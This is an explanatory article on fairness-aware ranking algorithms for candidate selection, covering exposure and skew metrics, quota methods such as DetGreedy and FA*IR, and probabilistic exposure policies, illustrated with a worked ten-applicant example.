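# Fairness-aware ranking algorithms: how they work, the demographic data they need, and why few selection systems use them

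## What is a fair ranking?

Fairness-aware ranking algorithms rank people, such as job applicants, so that each demographic group gets a set share of the top places or of the attention those places attract. These are usually protected groups, meaning people who share a trait, such as sex, race or age, that must not put them at a disadvantage under discrimination law or the system designer's own rules. Research on algorithmic fairness at first dealt mostly with yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. Computer scientists began adapting its ideas to ranked lists in about 2017. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) reports that LinkedIn tested one of the resulting methods on recruiters' searches in 2018 and then extended it to every user of its recruiting product.

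### From score to shortlist

A ranking system gives each candidate a relevance score, an estimate of how well the person fits, and sorts the candidates by that score. Some systems compute the score from a fixed formula. *Fairness in Ranking*, a survey by Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), uses the example of a university admissions officer who adds up each applicant's school grade and two test marks and interviews the four with the highest totals. Other systems learn the score from past cases. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, has a model that predicts how well a CV matches a job advertisement from the text of both. Its recruiters see the best matches from a database of more than 180,000 CVs and can then run their own searches. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, found that over 27 months the recruiters viewed an average of about 106 CVs and contacted about 23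 people per job.

Much of the selection therefore happens at the cut-off. Researchers call the first k places of a ranking the top-k. Recruiters never scroll to candidates far below the top-k, so those candidates are excluded without anyone reviewing or rejecting them.

A yes-or-no classifier handles each case separately and can approve everybody who qualifies. In a ranking, one candidate moves up only if another moves down, and one of two equally suitable people still has to come first. People also look more at higher positions regardless of what is in them, a tendency known as position bias. Documents at the top of search results get more clicks even when they are irrelevant, according to *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments* (2021). For these reasons, *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), on software that matches candidates to jobs,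 warns that definitions of fairness written for classifiers apply only imperfectly to rankings.

### Ten applicants

Suppose ten people apply for a job, six from group A and four from group B, and a ranker sorts them by score.

| Place | Group | Relevance score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 2 | A | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| 3 | A | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 4 | B | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| 5 | A | 0.86 | 0.39 |
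| 6 | A | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| 7 | B | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 8 | A | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| 9 | B | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 10 | B | 0.70 | 0.29 |

The last column models position bias by setting the attention at each place to 1/log2(1 + place), a discount that researchers often use. The tenth candidate therefore gets a bit over a quarter of the attention the first one gets. A candidate's exposure is the attention they can expect from their position. If the order changes from one search to the next, exposure is the average attention across the places the candidate might occupy.

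Sorting has turned a modest difference in scores into a much larger difference in attention. Group B's average score is 89% of group A's (0.78 against 0.875), but its average exposure is only 64% of A's (0.34 against 0.53).

The effect can be more extreme than this. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, imagined three men with scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. The average gap is 0.03. Sorted by score, the men get an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39, or 45% less. (The paper puts the loss at 30%, which roughly fits the absolute gap between the two figures.)

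The size of the measured disparity depends heavily on the discount, though, and Zehlike and colleagues note that the field has not agreed on one. *Fair ranking* (2022), a critical review, cites observations that attention falls almost exponentially down a list. If attention halved at every step in the ten-applicant example, the same ranking would give B an average exposure of 12% of A's.

### Places, exposure and like treatment

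Researchers have pursued at least three different aims in fair ranking, and an order of these ten people can satisfy one while failing another.

One is a share of places. The designer sets a target share for each group, meaning the proportion of places it ought to have, and compares it with the group's actual share of the top-k. Geyik and colleagues measure the difference with a quantity they call skew:

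skew at k = ln(group's share of the top-k / group's target share)

Zero means that the group has exactly its target, and a negative value means it has less. The logarithm makes the scale symmetrical, so that half the target and twice the target lie equally far from zero. In the example B makes up 40% of the pool. If 40% is also its target, B ought to have two of the top five places, and it has one. Its skew at 5 is ln(0.20/0.40) = ln(0.5), or about −0.69. A's is ln(0.80/0.60), about +0.29. MinSkew is the lowest skew of any group, here −0.69, and so describes how the worst-off group fares. (A reader who goes to the LinkedIn paper will find ln(0.5) given as −0.3. That is the base-10 logarithm, a slip.)

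Skew at 5 ignores the order within the top five. In an admissions example from Zehlike and colleagues, the pool has four men and four women, and the four highest scorers are three men and one woman. Replacing one of the men with the next-highest-scoring woman gives two of each, but the admissions officer interviews in ranked order, and the first two people on the list are still men. A stricter aim is therefore to have the right proportions in the first two places, the first three, and so on down the list.

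American employers know the share of places in another form, the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Under the guidelines of the EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, a ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, describe a selection procedure that passes 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.74, below the threshold. They also observe that many developers cite this rule when they want to show that a model is fair.

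In the ten-applicant example, an employer who interviews the top five selects four of six A's (66.7%) and one of four B's (25%), for a ratio of 0.375. The measure is very coarse with so few people. The result fails with one B in the top five, is a perfect 1.0 with two, and fails again with three because A then has the lower rate. Under the guidelines, a large difference may not amount to adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. Evidence good enough to justify a test as a pass/fail screen also may not justify using it to rank people. The guidelines may not last much longer, as a proposal to rescind them had reached the White House for review by October 2026, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

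Fairness can also be defined by each group's share of exposure, in one of two ways. The first requires equal average exposure for the groups. The second, which *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) adopts, requires exposure proportional to merit, so B, with 89% of A's average score, would get 89% of A's average exposure. Ranking by score gives B 64%, which meets neither standard. If the ranker moves the B applicant with a score of 0.80 up to fifth place, B holds two of the top five places, its skew is zero and its impact ratio is 1.0. But its average exposure rises only to 67% of A's, because the same applicants still hold the top three places, which get most of the attention.

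The remaining aim is fairness to individuals, which means treating people of similar merit similarly. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika, 2021) describes a formal version for classifiers, in which two people's outcomes may differ no more than the people themselves differ on an agreed measure of distance. Agreeing on the measure is the hard part, but even if everyone accepts the scores, sorting by them breaks the principle. The applicant in first place scores 3% more than the one in second but gets 58% more exposure, even though both belong to group A. No single list can fix this, which is one reason some methods vary the order from search to search.

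Individual fairness can also conflict with the group aims. The B applicant who moved up to fifth place passed two A applicants with scores of 0.86 and 0.84. Both can fairly say that they scored higher and lost a place because of their group. Whether their complaint is justified depends on how well the scores measure merit.

### Choosing the target share

So far, the target has been 40%, B's share of all applicants. This target reflects demographic parity, the principle that the chance of selection should not depend on group. The usual objection is that parity disregards qualifications. Pitoura and colleagues point out that it requires a fixed proportion of women among those hired even when few of the women who applied are well qualified.

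The main alternative is to use the group's share of *qualified* candidates. This follows the principle of equal opportunity, which holds that qualified people should have the same chance of selection regardless of group. LinkedIn chose this version and counted everyone who matched the recruiter's search criteria as qualified.

The choice can settle whether a ranking looks unfair at all. Suppose the job in the example requires a score of at least 0.80. Seven applicants qualify, five A's and two B's, so B's target falls from 40% to 29%. Its skew at 5 shrinks from −0.69 to −0.36. And 29% of five places is 1.4, so if the designer rounds down, B is entitled to one place, which it already has. The same list that was one B short now needs no correction. (The impact ratio among qualified applicants is still only 0.625, a fail, so the two measures disagree even here.)

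Equal opportunity depends on a judgment about who is qualified, and people disagree about how to make it. Zehlike and colleagues cite average marks in the mathematics part of the SAT, the US college admissions test, in 2015: 598 out of 800 for Asian test-takers, 534 for white, 457 for Latino and 428 for Black. Someone who believes that the test measures ability about equally well for every group will base targets on these scores. Others believe that the groups are equally able and that unequal schooling produced the gap, so they will think such targets pass the disadvantage on. The survey treats these positions as worldviews because no one can observe the underlying ability to check which is right.

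In hiring, the score may also reflect the prejudice of the people who supplied the data. Singh and Joachims define relevance as the share of employers who find a candidate suitable. They note in a footnote that the men's lead of 0.03 could arise simply because 3% of employers are biased against women.

Methods make different assumptions about this, sometimes without stating them. Stoyanovich, Zehlike and Yang (2023), in *Fairness in Ranking*, a tutorial that followed the survey, observe that methods which tie exposure to merit generally assume the scores are trustworthy, while those which leave merit out of the fairness definition tend to assume that the groups are equal. Some methods, including LinkedIn's, let the designer choose a point in between by setting the target. *Fairness in Ranking* also warns that the choice of groups matters, because a list can meet its targets for women and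 for Black candidates and still contain too few Black women.

### Measuring accuracy

Any departure from the score order makes a ranking less useful to the person searching, at least if the scores are right. Singh and Joachims start from an old result in information retrieval, the Probability Ranking Principle: as long as attention falls with position, sorting by expected relevance produces the most useful list. The standard measure of how far another order falls short is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). It multiplies each candidate's score by the attention weight of their position, adds up the products, and divides the total by the total for the best possible order. The score order therefore has an NDCG of 1.

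In the example, moving the B applicant with 0.80 up to fifth place lowers NDCG over all ten places to 0.9993. This correction may sacrifice very little quality, but NDCG changes little with any reordering when scores are this close together. Ranking all six A's above all four B's, so that a B with 0.88 sits below an A with 0.78, still gives 0.9988, and exactly reversing the score order gives 0.93. A ranking can therefore have a high NDCG even if it demotes an entire group. NDCG also assumes that the scores are correct. A drop shows that a ranking has moved away from the model's estimates, but doesn't show whether those estimates predict good work.

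### Where to intervene

A designer who wants a fairer ranking can change the training data, how the model is trained, or the ranking it produces. Computer scientists call these pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing.

Changing the data makes sense when a model would learn a bias from it, which can happen by accident. Zehlike and colleagues split their eight university applicants at random into six for training and two for testing, and all the men in the training set ranked above all the women. A model trained on those six could learn to rank men higher, and would then put the remaining man above the remaining woman even though she had the better score. Pitoura and colleagues explain that deleting the group label, the record of which group each person belongs to, is often not enough, because other details such as a postcode can indicate the group.

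Fair training, or in-processing, leaves the training examples unchanged and builds the fairness goal into what the model learns to do. Re-ranking, the usual form of post-processing, reorders the list after the model has scored it. Geyik and colleagues chose re-ranking for LinkedIn partly because it works with any scoring model. Another reason was that other software often alters the results after scoring, for instance by removing people who already work at the recruiter's company, so a correction made last applies to the list the recruiter sees.

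## How do algorithms reserve places for each group?

Most re-ranking methods reserve places by counting group members as they build the list from the top. Before filling each place, they compare the number of people from each group so far with a minimum. If a group is about to fall short, its highest-scoring remaining member gets the place. Otherwise, the place goes to the highest-scoring candidate left from any group. The methods differ mainly in how they set the minimum, so given the same ten applicants and 40% target for group B, one well-known method reorders the list and another leaves it unchanged.

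### Limits at every depth

An algorithm has to check each group's share at more than one cut-off, because recruiters stop reading at different points. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) examined search results from XING, a job platform that recruiters use mostly in German-speaking countries. Women made up 10% of the first ten results for "economist" but 27% of the first 40. For "market research analyst", men made up 20% of the first ten and 43% of the first 40.

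The methods therefore set limits for every prefix of the list, meaning the first place, the first two places, the first three, and so on. Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017), in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, put the problem in its general form. For every prefix and every group, the designer supplies two numbers:

lower bound ≤ members of the group in the first k places ≤ upper bound

The algorithm then finds the most valuable order that stays within all the bounds. The value might be the total of scores on which NDCG is based, with each score weighted by the attention its position gets.

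The limits have to be cumulative, counting everyone from the top of the list down to each position. *An optimization-based approach to ranking aggregation with weak order outputs* (2025) points out that limits on separate stretches of a list do almost nothing if the stretches are short. If each stretch holds one person and the target is a half, a member of either group always satisfies the limit, so one group could be missing from the whole upper part of the list. The limits also need rounding. Half of three places is one and a half, so a workable rule has to accept either one or two members of a group.

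If the groups don't overlap, a computer can solve this problem quickly. Each person counts towards only one group's limits, and within a group the higher scorer should always come first, so the only decision at each place is which group gets it. Celis and colleagues convert the task into a minimum-cost network flow problem, which well-known algorithms solve quickly. If there are only upper bounds, simply filling each place with the most valuable candidate who doesn't break a limit gives the best possible order.

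All of this takes the bounds as given. Somebody still has to decide what they should be.

### Rounding the target share

LinkedIn's engineers took the most direct route, which is to multiply the target share by the number of places and round. Geyik and colleagues require that, for a group with target share p,

⌊p × k⌋ ≤ members of the group in the first k places ≤ ⌈p × k⌉

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down (the floor) and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up (the ceiling). They consider the floor more important for fairness. The ceiling is there because the shares add up to 100%, so a group that gets too much takes it from another.

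Their simplest algorithm, DetGreedy, fills each place as follows:

1. Work out every group's floor and ceiling for the list including this place.
2. If any group would be below its floor, choose from those groups the one whose best remaining candidate has the highest score.
3. If none would, make the same choice among the groups that are still below their ceilings.

Suppose the same ten applicants are ranked with targets of 60% for A and 40% for B. Neither group is below its floor at the first two places, so those places go to the highest scorers, the A's with 0.95 and 0.92. At the third place B's floor rises to one (0.4 × 3 = 1.2, rounded down). B has nobody yet, so the B with 0.88 is placed ahead of the A with 0.90, who comes fourth. At the fifth place B's floor rises to two, and the B with 0.80 moves up from seventh. The full ranking is A A B A B A A B A B.

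B now holds two of the top five places, and its average exposure has risen from 64% of A's to 73%. Four of the 45 pairs of applicants have changed order, and in each an applicant from A now ranks below a lower-scoring applicant from B. The largest score gap in these pairs is 0.06, between the A applicant with 0.86 and the B applicant with 0.80.

DetGreedy sets a quota, which is the obvious objection to it. With these shares, the first five places hold three A's and two B's whatever the scores are. The quota can limit either group. If the four best applicants were all B's, the ceiling would still allow only two of them into the top five.

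There are replies to the objection. The quota applies to the list that a recruiter reads and leaves the recruiter free to contact anyone on it. LinkedIn also bases the target on the people who match the search, so it doesn't promote people who lack the stated requirements. Geyik and colleagues add a practical argument, that a recruiter can learn the gender mix of a talent pool and then see the same mix in the search results, which is easier to explain than a statistical test. None of this helps the A with 0.86. Celis and colleagues, who mostly had web pages and images in mind, accepted that two items of equal value could have very different chances of appearing, and warned that ranking people this way might need further thought. (Whether an employer may lawfully do it is a separate matter.)

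The strength of the objection depends on an assumption about merit built into the rounding rule. Matching the target at every depth makes sense if the groups are equally good at every level, so that the best five people should have the same mix as the whole pool and any other mix is the scorer's mistake. But even if the groups are equally good, small lists vary by chance. If the ten applicants are shuffled at random, the top five will contain exactly two B's only 48% of the time, so more than half the time DetGreedy would correct a top five that had nothing wrong with it.

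### Allowing for chance

FA\*IR, an algorithm that Zehlike and colleagues introduced in a 2017 paper of that name, compares a list with one filled by tossing a weighted coin for each place. The coin comes up B with probability p, the target share for group B, and the place goes to the best remaining candidate from the group the coin picked. FA\*IR treats this process as fair, even though it often puts fewer B's near the top than the target. A real list fails only if it has so few B's that the coin tosses would rarely give so few.

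The chance that the coin gives m or fewer B's in the first k places comes from the binomial distribution:

F(m; k, p) = the sum, for j from 0 to m, of C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j)

Here C(k, j) is the number of ways of choosing j places out of k. The designer picks a significance level, α, and a prefix fails if F is at or below it. With p = 0.4, the chance of no B's in four places is 0.6⁴, or 13%. In five places it is 7.8%. So with α = 0.1, a list can go four places without a B but not five. Repeating the calculation for every prefix produces a table of minimum counts, which is the only statistical input the algorithm needs.

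| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score order | A | A | A | B | A | A | B | A | B | B |
| B's so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Minimum, DetGreedy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Minimum, FA\*IR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

To build a list, FA\*IR sorts each group by score into its own queue and merges the two. If the table requires another B at the next place, the first person in the B queue gets it. Otherwise, the place goes to the higher scorer of the two people at the front of the queues. In the example, the score order already includes every B the table requires, so it doesn't change. One B in the top five is below the target, but the coin would produce one or none 34% of the time.

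The tolerance is wide. If all six A's had outscored all four B's, FA\*IR would only move one B up from seventh place to fifth, giving A A A A B A A B B B. DetGreedy would produce the same pattern of A's and B's as before, with two B's in the top five.

FA\*IR also sets no maximum, so it never limits how many members of a protected group can rank highly on their scores. It ranks each group's members by score and departs from score order between groups only when the protected group's share would otherwise be too low to attribute to chance. Zehlike and colleagues proved in the FA\*IR paper that, among lists that meet the minimums and keep each group in score order, theirs minimizes the greatest harm to any individual, measured as the largest score gap between a person and someone less qualified ranked above them.

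The paper answers the objection to quotas by leaving the user to judge whether one is justified. The algorithm can't tell whether a group's low position has a good explanation, so the user is expected to know already that it doesn't, and to take p, the group's minimum share, from a law or a voluntary commitment. The paper's examples are a US goal of 12% for workers with disabilities in federal agencies and a Spanish rule that at least 40% of the candidates in larger voting districts must be women. It describes the method as a tool for positive action, meaning measures that favour a disadvantaged group to correct its position.

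The test gives smaller groups less protection in the places that recruiters look at. At a significance level of 0.1, a list can run for 18 places without any member of a group whose target is 12%, because a coin with a 12% chance of heads would land tails 18 times in a row slightly more than 10% of the time. DetGreedy's floor would require a member of the group by the ninth place.

Testing one list at a time can also miss a steady bias. Having one B or none in the top five is unremarkable in a single search. Chance alone would produce that result in ten unrelated searches in a row only about 2 times in 100,000, yet each of the ten lists would pass if it had one B by fifth place and another by ninth.

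### Correcting for many tests

Testing a list at every prefix gives it several chances to fail. In the ten-place table, a list fails if it has no B by the fifth place or only one by the ninth. The coin produces such lists 11.1% of the time instead of the intended 10%, and the excess grows with the length of the list. FA\*IR therefore lowers the significance level of each test until the tests together reject the intended proportion of fair lists. The standard formula for independent tests would overcorrect, because a list short of B's at place 20 is probably also short at place 21. For p = 0.4 and an overall level of 0.1, the corrected level is 0.0222 for a list of 100 places and 0.0099 for a list of 1,000.

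A longer list needs a lower significance level, which makes each test more lenient and so gives less protection at the top. Without the correction, the first B must appear by the fifth place. With it, the first B must appear by the eighth place in a list of 100 and by the tenth in a list of 1,000. A designer who mainly cares about the first page of results would do better to apply the method to that page alone.

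The original correction also broke down for very short lists with a low target share. Minimum counts are whole numbers, so a short list has few possible tables. In the ten-place example, the next more lenient table doesn't require a B until sixth place and rejects 8.7% of fair lists, so no significance level gives exactly 10%. Zehlike, Sühr and Castillo (2020) repaired the correction in *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA\*IR with Two Protected Groups*. Their version calculates the exact rejection rate of a table and searches for the table that comes closest to the intended rate.

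### When the pool is small

The odds of FA\*IR's coin stay the same even after most of the B's have been placed. *hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) replaces the coin with names drawn from a hat. Each draw removes someone, so the chance that the next name is a B depends on who is left. The number of B's in the first k places follows the hypergeometric distribution. This is nearly the same as the coin's binomial distribution when the list is a small part of the pool, but the two begin to diverge once the list includes more than about 10% of it.

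For a recruiter with ten applicants and five interview slots, the chance of no B's in the top five falls from 7.8% to 2.4%. At the same 0.1 level, before any correction for repeated tests, the method requires one B by the fourth place, two by the seventh, three by the ninth and four by the tenth. The B's hold exactly those places in the score order, so the list still passes, but it would fail if either of the first two B's moved down one place.

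Cartier van Dissel and colleagues tried both tests on students ranked by grades at an elite university that had recently admitted more people from low-income families. In a cohort of 56, of whom 58% had low socioeconomic status, both tests found these students under-represented towards the top. In another cohort, women did better than men, and roughly the last 30% of the list was entirely male. Only the hypergeometric test flagged this as unfair to the men. That test treats the bottom of the list just like the top, which is useful when lower places still bring some benefit, such as a spot on a waiting list.

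The correction has no convenient formula because successive draws depend on each other. Instead, the method shuffles the pool many times, records the lowest p-value of any prefix in each shuffle, and sets the significance level so that only the chosen share of shuffles would fail the test.

The paper also describes a softer quota. Suppose 30 of 100 candidates belong to the protected group and the organisers want a 50% share. A strict rule of one in two would use up all 30 protected candidates by the 60th place and leave the last 40 places to everyone else. The softer version gives each protected candidate 2.33 times the chance of being picked that anyone else has in each draw. The group's expected share starts at 50% and falls back towards 30% further down the list. This weakens the quota in the middle of the list, which Cartier van Dissel and colleagues argue may make such policies easier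 to accept. Like the original FA\*IR, their method handles only two groups.

### Four or more groups

DetGreedy accepts any number of groups, but with four or more it can leave a group below its floor. Suppose groups W and X have targets of 35% each, Y and Z have targets of 15% each, and the two highest scorers are one from Y and one from Z. DetGreedy gives them the first two places because no floor applies yet. At the third place, the floors for W and X both rise to one (0.35 × 3 = 1.05, rounded down), so both groups need the one available place.

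Geyik and colleagues proved that this can't happen with two or three groups. At any point, each group is owed its target share of the places filled so far, minus the places it already has. A group must get the next place if it would otherwise be owed a whole one, so two groups can both require that place only if they would be owed at least two between them. The total owed to some groups equals the total by which others are ahead, and the ceiling keeps each group less than a full place ahead. With three groups, only one can be ahead while the other two are owed places, so those two are owed less than one place in total, and the next step adds less than one more. With four groups, two can be ahead at once, as Y and Z are here.

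LinkedIn's other algorithms avoid this problem by taking into account the minimums that apply further down the list. When no group is below its minimum, DetCons favours the group whose next deadline comes soonest, regardless of score. In the example, it fills the first four places with W's and X's, and the two top scorers come fifth and sixth. DetRelaxed does nearly the same, but it rounds the deadlines up to whole places and uses scores to break the resulting ties. Neither algorithm missed a minimum in a million simulated rankings for each number of groups from two to ten, though nobody had proved that they never would.

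DetConstSort has been proven to meet every group's minimum. It adds a candidate only when their group's minimum requires one more, then moves higher scorers above lower scorers as long as this pushes no one past the last place that still meets their group's minimum. There is always enough room because the groups' shares add up to 100%, so the minimums, which are rounded down, never reserve more than k of the first k places. If the Y candidate scores higher than the Z candidate, the order in the example becomes Y W X Z W X, which meets every minimum and still puts the best candidate first. With the original ten applicants, DetConstSort gives the same order as DetGreedy.

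LinkedIn nevertheless deployed DetGreedy because it was the simplest to build and stayed closest to the score order in the simulations. The company was also using it for gender, and with three or fewer categories DetGreedy is guaranteed to meet the minimum for each group.

### People who belong to several groups

So far each person has belonged to one group, but real people have a sex, a race and an age, and limits on all of these at once can make a list harder to fill. Suppose a list of three may contain at most one man, one white person and one person under 40. If the top scorer is a white man of 35, putting him first uses up all three limits, and the other two places can go only to women aged 40 or over who aren't white. If no such women applied, the list can't be finished, even though a white woman of 50, a Black man of 50 and a Black woman of 35 would have filled it within the limits.

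Celis and colleagues proved that when a person can have three or more of the listed traits, even deciding whether a valid ranking exists is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Each person chosen counts toward several limits at once, so the task includes a classic packing puzzle in which every piece fills several slots and no two pieces may share one. The general problem remains hard even if a ranking may violate the limits by some fixed factor. If there are plenty of candidates of every kind, a fast approximate method works for upper limits, but it can exceed a limit by up to a factor of two.

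Algorithms usually handle overlapping groups by turning them into separate ones. Geyik and colleagues suggest combining the traits, so that three gender categories and three age bands become nine groups, each with its own target. Separate targets for sex and race can miss Black women, so *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (2026) similarly adds "Black Female" as a category with its own limit.

Crossing the traits creates nine groups, well past the point where DetGreedy becomes unreliable. The new groups are also small, and a group with a 5% target is not guaranteed a place in the first 19. Celis and colleagues have an exact method for overlapping traits that is practical if few distinct combinations occur, but its running time grows roughly as the number of places raised to the power of the number of combinations. For a list of 100, going from four combinations to eight multiplies the upper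 bound on running time by more than 100 million.

*Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints* (Ando and Yokoi, 2026) shows that a simple greedy procedure still works when overlapping groups are nested, as women over 50 are within women, provided that the limits at different depths are compatible. The procedure finds the valid order that reverses the fewest pairs from the original. Groups defined by sex and race overlap without being nested, so this result doesn't cover the hardest and most common case. The paper also considers a situation familiar to many employers, in which two interviewers each rank the candidates. Finding the best compromise between their lists is easy, but it becomes NP-hard when there is a quota for the top places, even if the groups don't overlap.

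### Traits that don't come in groups

Age has no natural groups. A designer who splits it at 40 treats a 41-year-old the same as a 64-year-old but differently from a 39-year-old. In *Fair Bubble Sort*, Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues (2026) avoid the split by looking at every pair of people and counting how often the older person ranks lower and how often higher. The difference between the two counts, divided by the number of pairs, is a correlation between age and position (Kendall's tau). Zero means that older people have no overall tendency to rank higher or lower than younger people.

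The algorithm swaps two neighbours that are in the more common kind of order. This reduces the difference between the number of pairs in each kind of order by exactly two, because no other pair changes order. The algorithm repeats this until the correlation is within the limit the designer set. No swap of neighbours can reduce the difference by more than two, so no method can reach the limit by reversing fewer pairs.

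Another version always swaps the eligible neighbours with the closest scores, because reversing two people with nearly equal scores seems less serious than reversing two with very different ones. It isn't always optimal. In 699,282 small test cases, its worst result caused 1.46 times the minimum possible disruption. Ferrara and colleagues compared this version with FA\*IR and DetConstSort, which had to use age or another trait divided into bands, on four datasets that included criminal risk scores and law school records. Their version reached the same level of fairness with less disruption on all four, which isn't surprising because they measured fairness by the correlation that their method controls and the others don't.

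The bigger limitation for hiring is that a correlation over the whole list is a poor guide to the order at the top. Suppose ten people are ranked by age, youngest first, so the correlation is 1. Reversing places four to ten takes 21 swaps and lowers the correlation to 0.07. The basic version of the algorithm could well choose those swaps, because it treats all eligible swaps alike. The list would then be almost perfectly fair by this measure, even though the three youngest people would still hold the first three places.

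## How do algorithms share out attention?

Some methods set each group's share of exposure instead of reserving places. They usually vary the order from one search to the next using a ranking policy, a rule that gives each possible order a probability.

Suppose a recruiting site shows the ten applicants in the order B B A A B A A B A A about 35% of the time and in score order otherwise. Within each group, applicants always appear in score order. The first order gives B an average exposure of 0.58 and A 0.37, compared with 0.34 and 0.53 in score order. Over many searches, B averages 0.42 and A 0.47, so B's exposure is about 89% of A's, which matches the ratio of their average scores.

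This mixture illustrates the idea but isn't optimal. Its average NDCG is 0.993, while another policy reaches the same 89% with an NDCG of 0.996.

### Finding the best policy

Ten people can appear in more than 3.6 million orders, too many for a computer to sensibly choose a probability for each one. Singh and Joachims avoid this by noticing that a candidate's exposure depends only on how often they take each place. A policy for ten people therefore reduces to a table, or matrix, of 100 numbers, where the entry P(i, j) is the probability that candidate i takes place j. Each row adds up to 1 because every candidate is always somewhere in the list, and each column adds up to 1 because someone always fills every place.

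If v(j) is the attention at place j and u(i) is candidate i's relevance score, then

exposure of i = the sum, over all places j, of P(i, j) × v(j)

expected utility = the sum, over all candidates i, of u(i) × exposure of i

The second quantity is the average of the total on which NDCG is based. Both quantities are sums of the table's entries multiplied by fixed numbers, so finding the best table is a linear programme, which standard software solves exactly and quickly. The software finds the table with the highest expected utility among those that have valid rows and columns and meet a fairness constraint. *Hidden Disparities in Ranking*, published in October 2026, still describes policies with the same kind of table.

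The recruiter needs a list, though, and the solution is a table of probabilities. A procedure called the Birkhoff-von Neumann decomposition splits it into actual rankings:

1. Find an order in which every candidate takes a place where their probability is above zero. A theorem guarantees that there is one.
2. Give that order a weight equal to the smallest of those probabilities, and subtract the weight from each entry used.
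3. Repeat with what remains until the table is empty.

Each round reduces at least one entry to zero, so the procedure must end. It needs at most (N − 1)² + 1 rankings for N candidates, or 82 for ten people. *Towards Efficient Pareto-optimal Utility-Fairness between Groups in Repeated Rankings* (2024) describes an alternative that works with the candidates' exposures instead of the full table and needs at most N rankings. For each search, the site draws one of the rankings at random according to the weights. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, so that a recruiter who repeats a search sees the same order.

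### Three constraints

Singh and Joachims give three constraints for a pair of groups. In the formulas below, exposure and merit are the group's average exposure and average score. Clicks are the group's average of score times exposure, assuming that an employer clicks on a candidate they both notice and find suitable. The last column gives the best policy for the ten applicants.

| Aim | Constraint | How often a B comes first |
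|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure | exposure(A) = exposure(B) | 53% |
| Exposure in proportion to merit | exposure(A) / merit(A) = exposure(B) / merit(B) | 19% |
| Clicks in proportion to merit | clicks(A) / merit(A) = clicks(B) / merit(B) | 48% |

(The paper calls these demographic parity, disparate treatment and disparate impact. The last two are terms from US discrimination law, where they mean something else.)

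All three policies mix the same two lists, A B A A B A A B A B and B A A A B A A B A B, and differ only in how often they show each one. This is because a group constraint works like a bonus on one group's scores. Under the first two policies, the bonus is 0.07, which brings the best B (0.88) level with the best A (0.95), and the lottery breaks the tie. Under the policy for clicks, it is about 8% of the score.

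The click constraint produces nearly equal exposure because better candidates get more clicks from the same amount of attention. If the designer applies it to individuals instead of groups, everyone must get exactly the same exposure regardless of score. Singh and Joachims acknowledge that this may make sense only if the site ranks people at random.

In the paper's example of three men and three women with nearly equal scores, equal exposure lowers utility by only 0.4%. But the policy would be the same if the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and roughly every other place in the ranking would then go to someone almost no employer wanted.

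Exposure in proportion to merit avoids that problem but may be impossible to achieve. Even if all six A's rank above all four B's, A's average exposure is only 1.78 times B's. If A's average merit were twice B's, every possible ranking would give B more exposure than its merit warrants. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* notes the same difficulty for individuals, since a candidate with a score close to zero still has to go somewhere in the list and so gets some exposure.

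Group constraints also don't determine how exposure is divided among a group's members. Under the best merit-proportional policy, the top applicant in group A gets 86% more exposure than the second-best, whose score is 3% lower. The gap was 58% when applicants were ranked by score, so correcting exposure between the groups widened the gap between these two applicants.

### Settling up over many searches

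Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, deal with individuals directly. They keep an account for each person of the attention received so far and the attention deserved, which is the person's share of the total relevance score in each ranking. A series of rankings is fair if

total attention received / total relevance

is the same for everyone. If it is, every group also gets attention in proportion to its relevance, so the method doesn't need group labels.

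For each new ranking, the algorithm looks for the order that minimizes the sum of everyone's gap between attention received and attention deserved, both counted as running totals across rankings. It rejects any order whose ranking quality, measured by NDCG, falls below a minimum that the designer sets. Because each person must take exactly one place, this is an integer programme, which is harder to solve than a linear one. Biega and colleagues therefore reorder only 100 people at a time, combining the highest scorers with those owed the most attention.

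This method doesn't rely on chance, but it can take a long time to give everyone their fair share of attention. In one simulation, 100 people had equal scores and only first place got attention. Unfairness returned to zero once every 100 rankings, after each person had been first once. With 3,944 Airbnb listings in Boston, it came close to zero about once every 3,944 rankings. The quality floor can also stop the method from making up for past shortfalls in attention. When scores fell exponentially down the list and only first place got attention, a floor of 0.5 or more prevented any change to the score order.

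A recruiting platform that searches the same database every day might eventually make up for attention that candidates should have received in earlier rankings, but an employer who ranks ten applicants once cannot. Timing matters even on a large platform because, as *Fair ranking* points out, candidates need to be seen before the vacancies are filled. Balancing attention across different kinds of search is also a problem, because an accountant who received too little attention in searches for permanent jobs may gain little from coming first in searches for temporary ones. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) therefore proposes measuring exposure separately for each query.

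### Attention from the right employers

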